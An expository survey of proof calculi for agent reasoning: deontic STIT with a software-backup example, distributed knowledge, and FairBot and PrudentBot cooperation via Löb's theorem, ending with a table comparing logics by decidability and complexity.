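A model describes a single moment of choice. Its worlds are the ways things could turn out, and each agent's options divide the worlds into groups. Choosing an option narrows the outcome down to one group, and the other agents' choices settle the rest. Any combination of the agents' choices must be possible. Some options are best for an agent, and every agent has at least one. For an agent a, the main operators are:

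| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| □A | A holds in every world, whatever anybody does |
| ◇A | A holds in some world |
| [a]A | A holds in every world that a's current choice allows |
| ⊗A | A holds in every world that is best for a, so a ought to see to it that A |

Suppose a company's software agent ought to make sure that a backup exists by midnight. Let b stand for "a backup exists" and c for "the files are copied to the cloud". Copying them there guarantees a backup. Does it follow that the agent ought to copy them to the cloud? As a sequent, the question is whether

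⊗b, □(c → b) ⇒ ⊗c

is provable. Lyon and van Berkel's own example has the same form, with a person who has promised to return a hammer and could walk there. The search fails, and a countermodel explains why:

| World | Agent's choice | c | b | Best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy to the cloud | true | true | no |
| 2 | Copy to a local disk | false | true | yes |
| 3 | Do nothing | false | false | no |

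The duty to have a backup holds, since b is true in the only best world, but there is no duty to use the cloud, because a local copy is enough.

The answer changes if the cloud is the *only* way to make a backup, so that □(b → c) replaces □(c → b). In Lyon and van Berkel's labelled calculus, the backward search now succeeds:

1. To prove ⊗c, take an arbitrary world u that is best for the agent, and prove c at u.
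2. Since ⊗b is an assumption and u is best, b holds at u.
3. Since □(b → c) is an assumption, b → c holds at u.
4. Therefore c holds at u.

The same procedure can check whether a planned action complies with the agent's duties. Copying to the cloud complies if the assumptions do not imply ⊗¬c, a duty not to copy. The assumptions in the original scenario do not imply this duty, because world 1 could also be among the best. Passing this test means only that the action breaks no stated duty.

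Another use is to find duties that an agent cannot fulfil together. Suppose that the agent also ought to keep the network idle tonight, but that making the backup would prevent this. Some option is best for the agent and allows only best worlds, so choosing it would have to ensure both the backup and the idle network. This is impossible, so the assumptions contradict each other and imply anything, even a duty to delete all the files. Anyone using this logic should therefore run the consistency check before asking what the agent ought to do.

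For the same reason, ⊗b → ◇[a]b is a theorem, which means that if the agent ought to ensure a backup, it can. Philosophers read "ought implies can" in several ways. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026), an updated version of a 2021 conference paper, gives sequent calculi for different readings and uses countermodels to show that some of the principles are independent of each other.

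The decision procedure needs a loop check. Lyon and van Berkel give the example ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, for two agents with at most two options each. To make the formula false, the search must link every world to one where p is false, reachable under agent 1's choice, and to one where q is false, reachable under agent 2's choice. Any worlds added to meet this requirement must meet it too, so the search can go on forever. The procedure therefore stops expanding a world when it has the same formulas and the same "best" markings as one of its ancestors other than the starting world. If the search finds no proof, that ancestor replaces the unexpanded world in the countermodel. Lyon and van Berkel note that an earlier published procedure for STIT without duties lacked such a check and can run forever on this example.

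Deontic STIT was already known to be decidable, because Yuko Murakami had proved in 2004 that every unprovable formula has a finite countermodel. The calculus also gives a proof or a specific countermodel to explain the answer. The problem is still hard even without duties, since deciding whether a formula has a model is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several. With several agents, it is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check in exponential time.

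Lyon and van Berkel's logic also covers only one moment, so the deadline "by midnight" is part of what b means. Rong and Ding's logic can express a duty that persists from one moment to the next. Duties that arise from a violation, such as reporting a missed backup, require conditional obligations, which Lyon and van Berkel leave to future work.

### What several agents know together

Some questions about agents concern information rather than duty. Suppose one monitoring program knows that an empty log means the sensor has failed, and another knows that the log is empty. Neither knows that the sensor has failed, but they could deduce it by combining what they know. Logicians call this distributed knowledge and write D₁₂A for "agents 1 and 2 together know A".

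*Uniform Agent-interpolation of Distributed Knowledge* (Su 2026) builds on an earlier sequent calculus by Ryo Murai and Katsuhiko Sano. The calculus's main rule extends the rule for □ in the logic K. With it, one proves that a group knows A by keeping only the assumptions about what that group or part of it knows, removing the outermost knowledge operator from each, and proving A from what is left.

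With p for "the log is empty" and q for "the sensor has failed", the rule reduces

D₁(p → q), D₂p ⇒ D₁₂q

to p → q, p ⇒ q, which is provable. If the goal is D₁q instead, the rule must drop D₂p, because agent 2 is not part of the group. What remains is p → q ⇒ q, which fails when p and q are both false. Two short searches thus show that the programs have to communicate before either can raise the alarm.

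In this basic logic, every backward step makes the sequent smaller, so the search always ends. This remains true if we add the condition that no single agent's information is contradictory. Su restricts the condition to single agents because consistent agents can contradict each other. If agent 1 believes p and agent 2 believes ¬p, their pooled beliefs are inconsistent.

Neither logic requires that what an agent "knows" is true. Adding this requirement introduces a rule that adds p when D₁p is present and keeps D₁p, so proof search can apply the rule forever. Su therefore gives a second calculus that prevents such loops. A finite-model argument gives another proof that cut is admissible.

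Su's main result is a method for "forgetting" agents. Given a formula, it computes the strongest consequence that does not mention certain letters and agents. An engineer could use it to find out what a specification still guarantees about the other agents after one is removed.

### Programs that reason about each other's proofs

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version where the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they play.

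A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can achieve mutual cooperation, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

Barasz and colleagues instead use FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

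It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each waits for a proof about the other. Let A mean that the first cooperates, and B that the second does. With □ for "Peano arithmetic proves", the two programs satisfy

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Löb's theorem determines which outcome follows from these formulas, although mutual defection looks just as consistent with them as mutual cooperation. The theorem states that if arithmetic proves □C → C, then it also proves C.

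1. □B → A and □A → B, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, since a proof of a conjunction gives a proof of each part.
3. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Arithmetic therefore proves that both cooperate, and each program finds the proof it is looking for. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result.

The cut-free rule of GL reaches the same conclusion by search. The two equivalences are available in every world:

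1. To prove A, prove □B.
2. To prove □B, move to a new world, add □B to the assumptions and prove B there.
3. To prove B, prove □A.
4. To prove □A, move to another new world, add □A to the assumptions and prove A there.
5. To prove A, prove □B, which has been an assumption since step 2.

Without the assumption added in step 2, the proof search would loop, as it does for Löb's axiom in K4, and both programs would defect in the resulting countermodel.

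Barasz and colleagues extend this to a class of "modal agents", whose decisions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler modal agents. Two modal agents' formulas always have exactly one joint solution, up to provable equivalence, and a program can compute it. The computation uses worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world accesses all those with lower numbers, so □C is true at a world if C is true at every lower one. At world 0, every formula that begins with □ is true, because there are no lower worlds. The computation proceeds upwards from there until the formulas' values stop changing. If arithmetic proves only truths, the final value is what the agent actually does.

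Barasz and colleagues see one weakness in FairBot. It cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it *and* a stronger theory, arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot needs the stronger theory because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if arithmetic does not prove a falsehood, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic cannot prove this about itself.

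The table shows the first program's action at each world.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

Decidability makes this short calculation possible for modal agents. No algorithm can settle every question about what arithmetic proves, so without the calculation each pair of programs might need its own argument. Barasz and colleagues used a program to check their results. The calculation uses finite models. A cut-free calculus gives the same answers, together with a proof, but is not needed here.

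PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party, because a modal agent that looks only at how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. No modal agent does best against every opponent. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so reward behaviour that is otherwise foolish.

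Barasz and colleagues stress that the setting is artificial, since it assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability and run possibly enormous computations. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* addresses the second assumption with a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation for FairBot to show that two FairBots form an equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

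### From a formula to a trained agent

The methods in the agent cases can establish whether one formula follows from others, but not whether a trained system, such as a language model, fits the formulas. For example, the proof about the backup shows what the software agent ought to do if its options and duties are as described. The agent may have options that nobody listed, or may not act on its duties.

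In the logic of distributed knowledge, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, but no real system does. FairBot's guarantee holds because its code is a proof search. A neural network computes its output from numerical weights, and publishing the weights does not give a formula for how the network will treat an opponent.

The methods in this section do not check the network itself, unlike the safety proofs for neural controllers in cars and aircraft. Without such a check, a proved duty is a requirement to test the system against, and the system may fail the test.

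### The logics compared

The table below covers the main candidates. "Complexity" refers to deciding whether a formula is provable. The STIT figures are for the logic without duties, so they are lower bounds for the version with duties.

| Logic | What it expresses | Cut-free calculus | Decidable | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthologic | Yes-or-no facts, without distribution | Yes | Yes | Quadratic time |
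| Classical propositional logic | Yes-or-no facts | Yes | Yes | co-NP-complete |
| Binder | If-then access rules | Not needed to answer queries | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Garg and Pfenning's authorization logic | Who says what, with quantifiers | Yes | No | – |
| Distributed knowledge, basic version | What groups of agents know together | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Deontic STIT | Choices and duties at one moment | Yes, with labels | Yes | co-NP-complete for one agent, co-NEXPTIME-complete for several |
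| GL | What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear temporal logic | Sequences of moments | Yes, with cyclic proofs | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Bunched implications | Shared and separate resources | Yes | No | – |
| Full propositional linear logic | Resources that proofs use up | Yes | No | – |
| Differential dynamic logic | Programs combined with continuous motion | No, some differential cuts are necessary | No | – |
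| First-order logic | Objects, relations and quantifiers | Yes | No | – |
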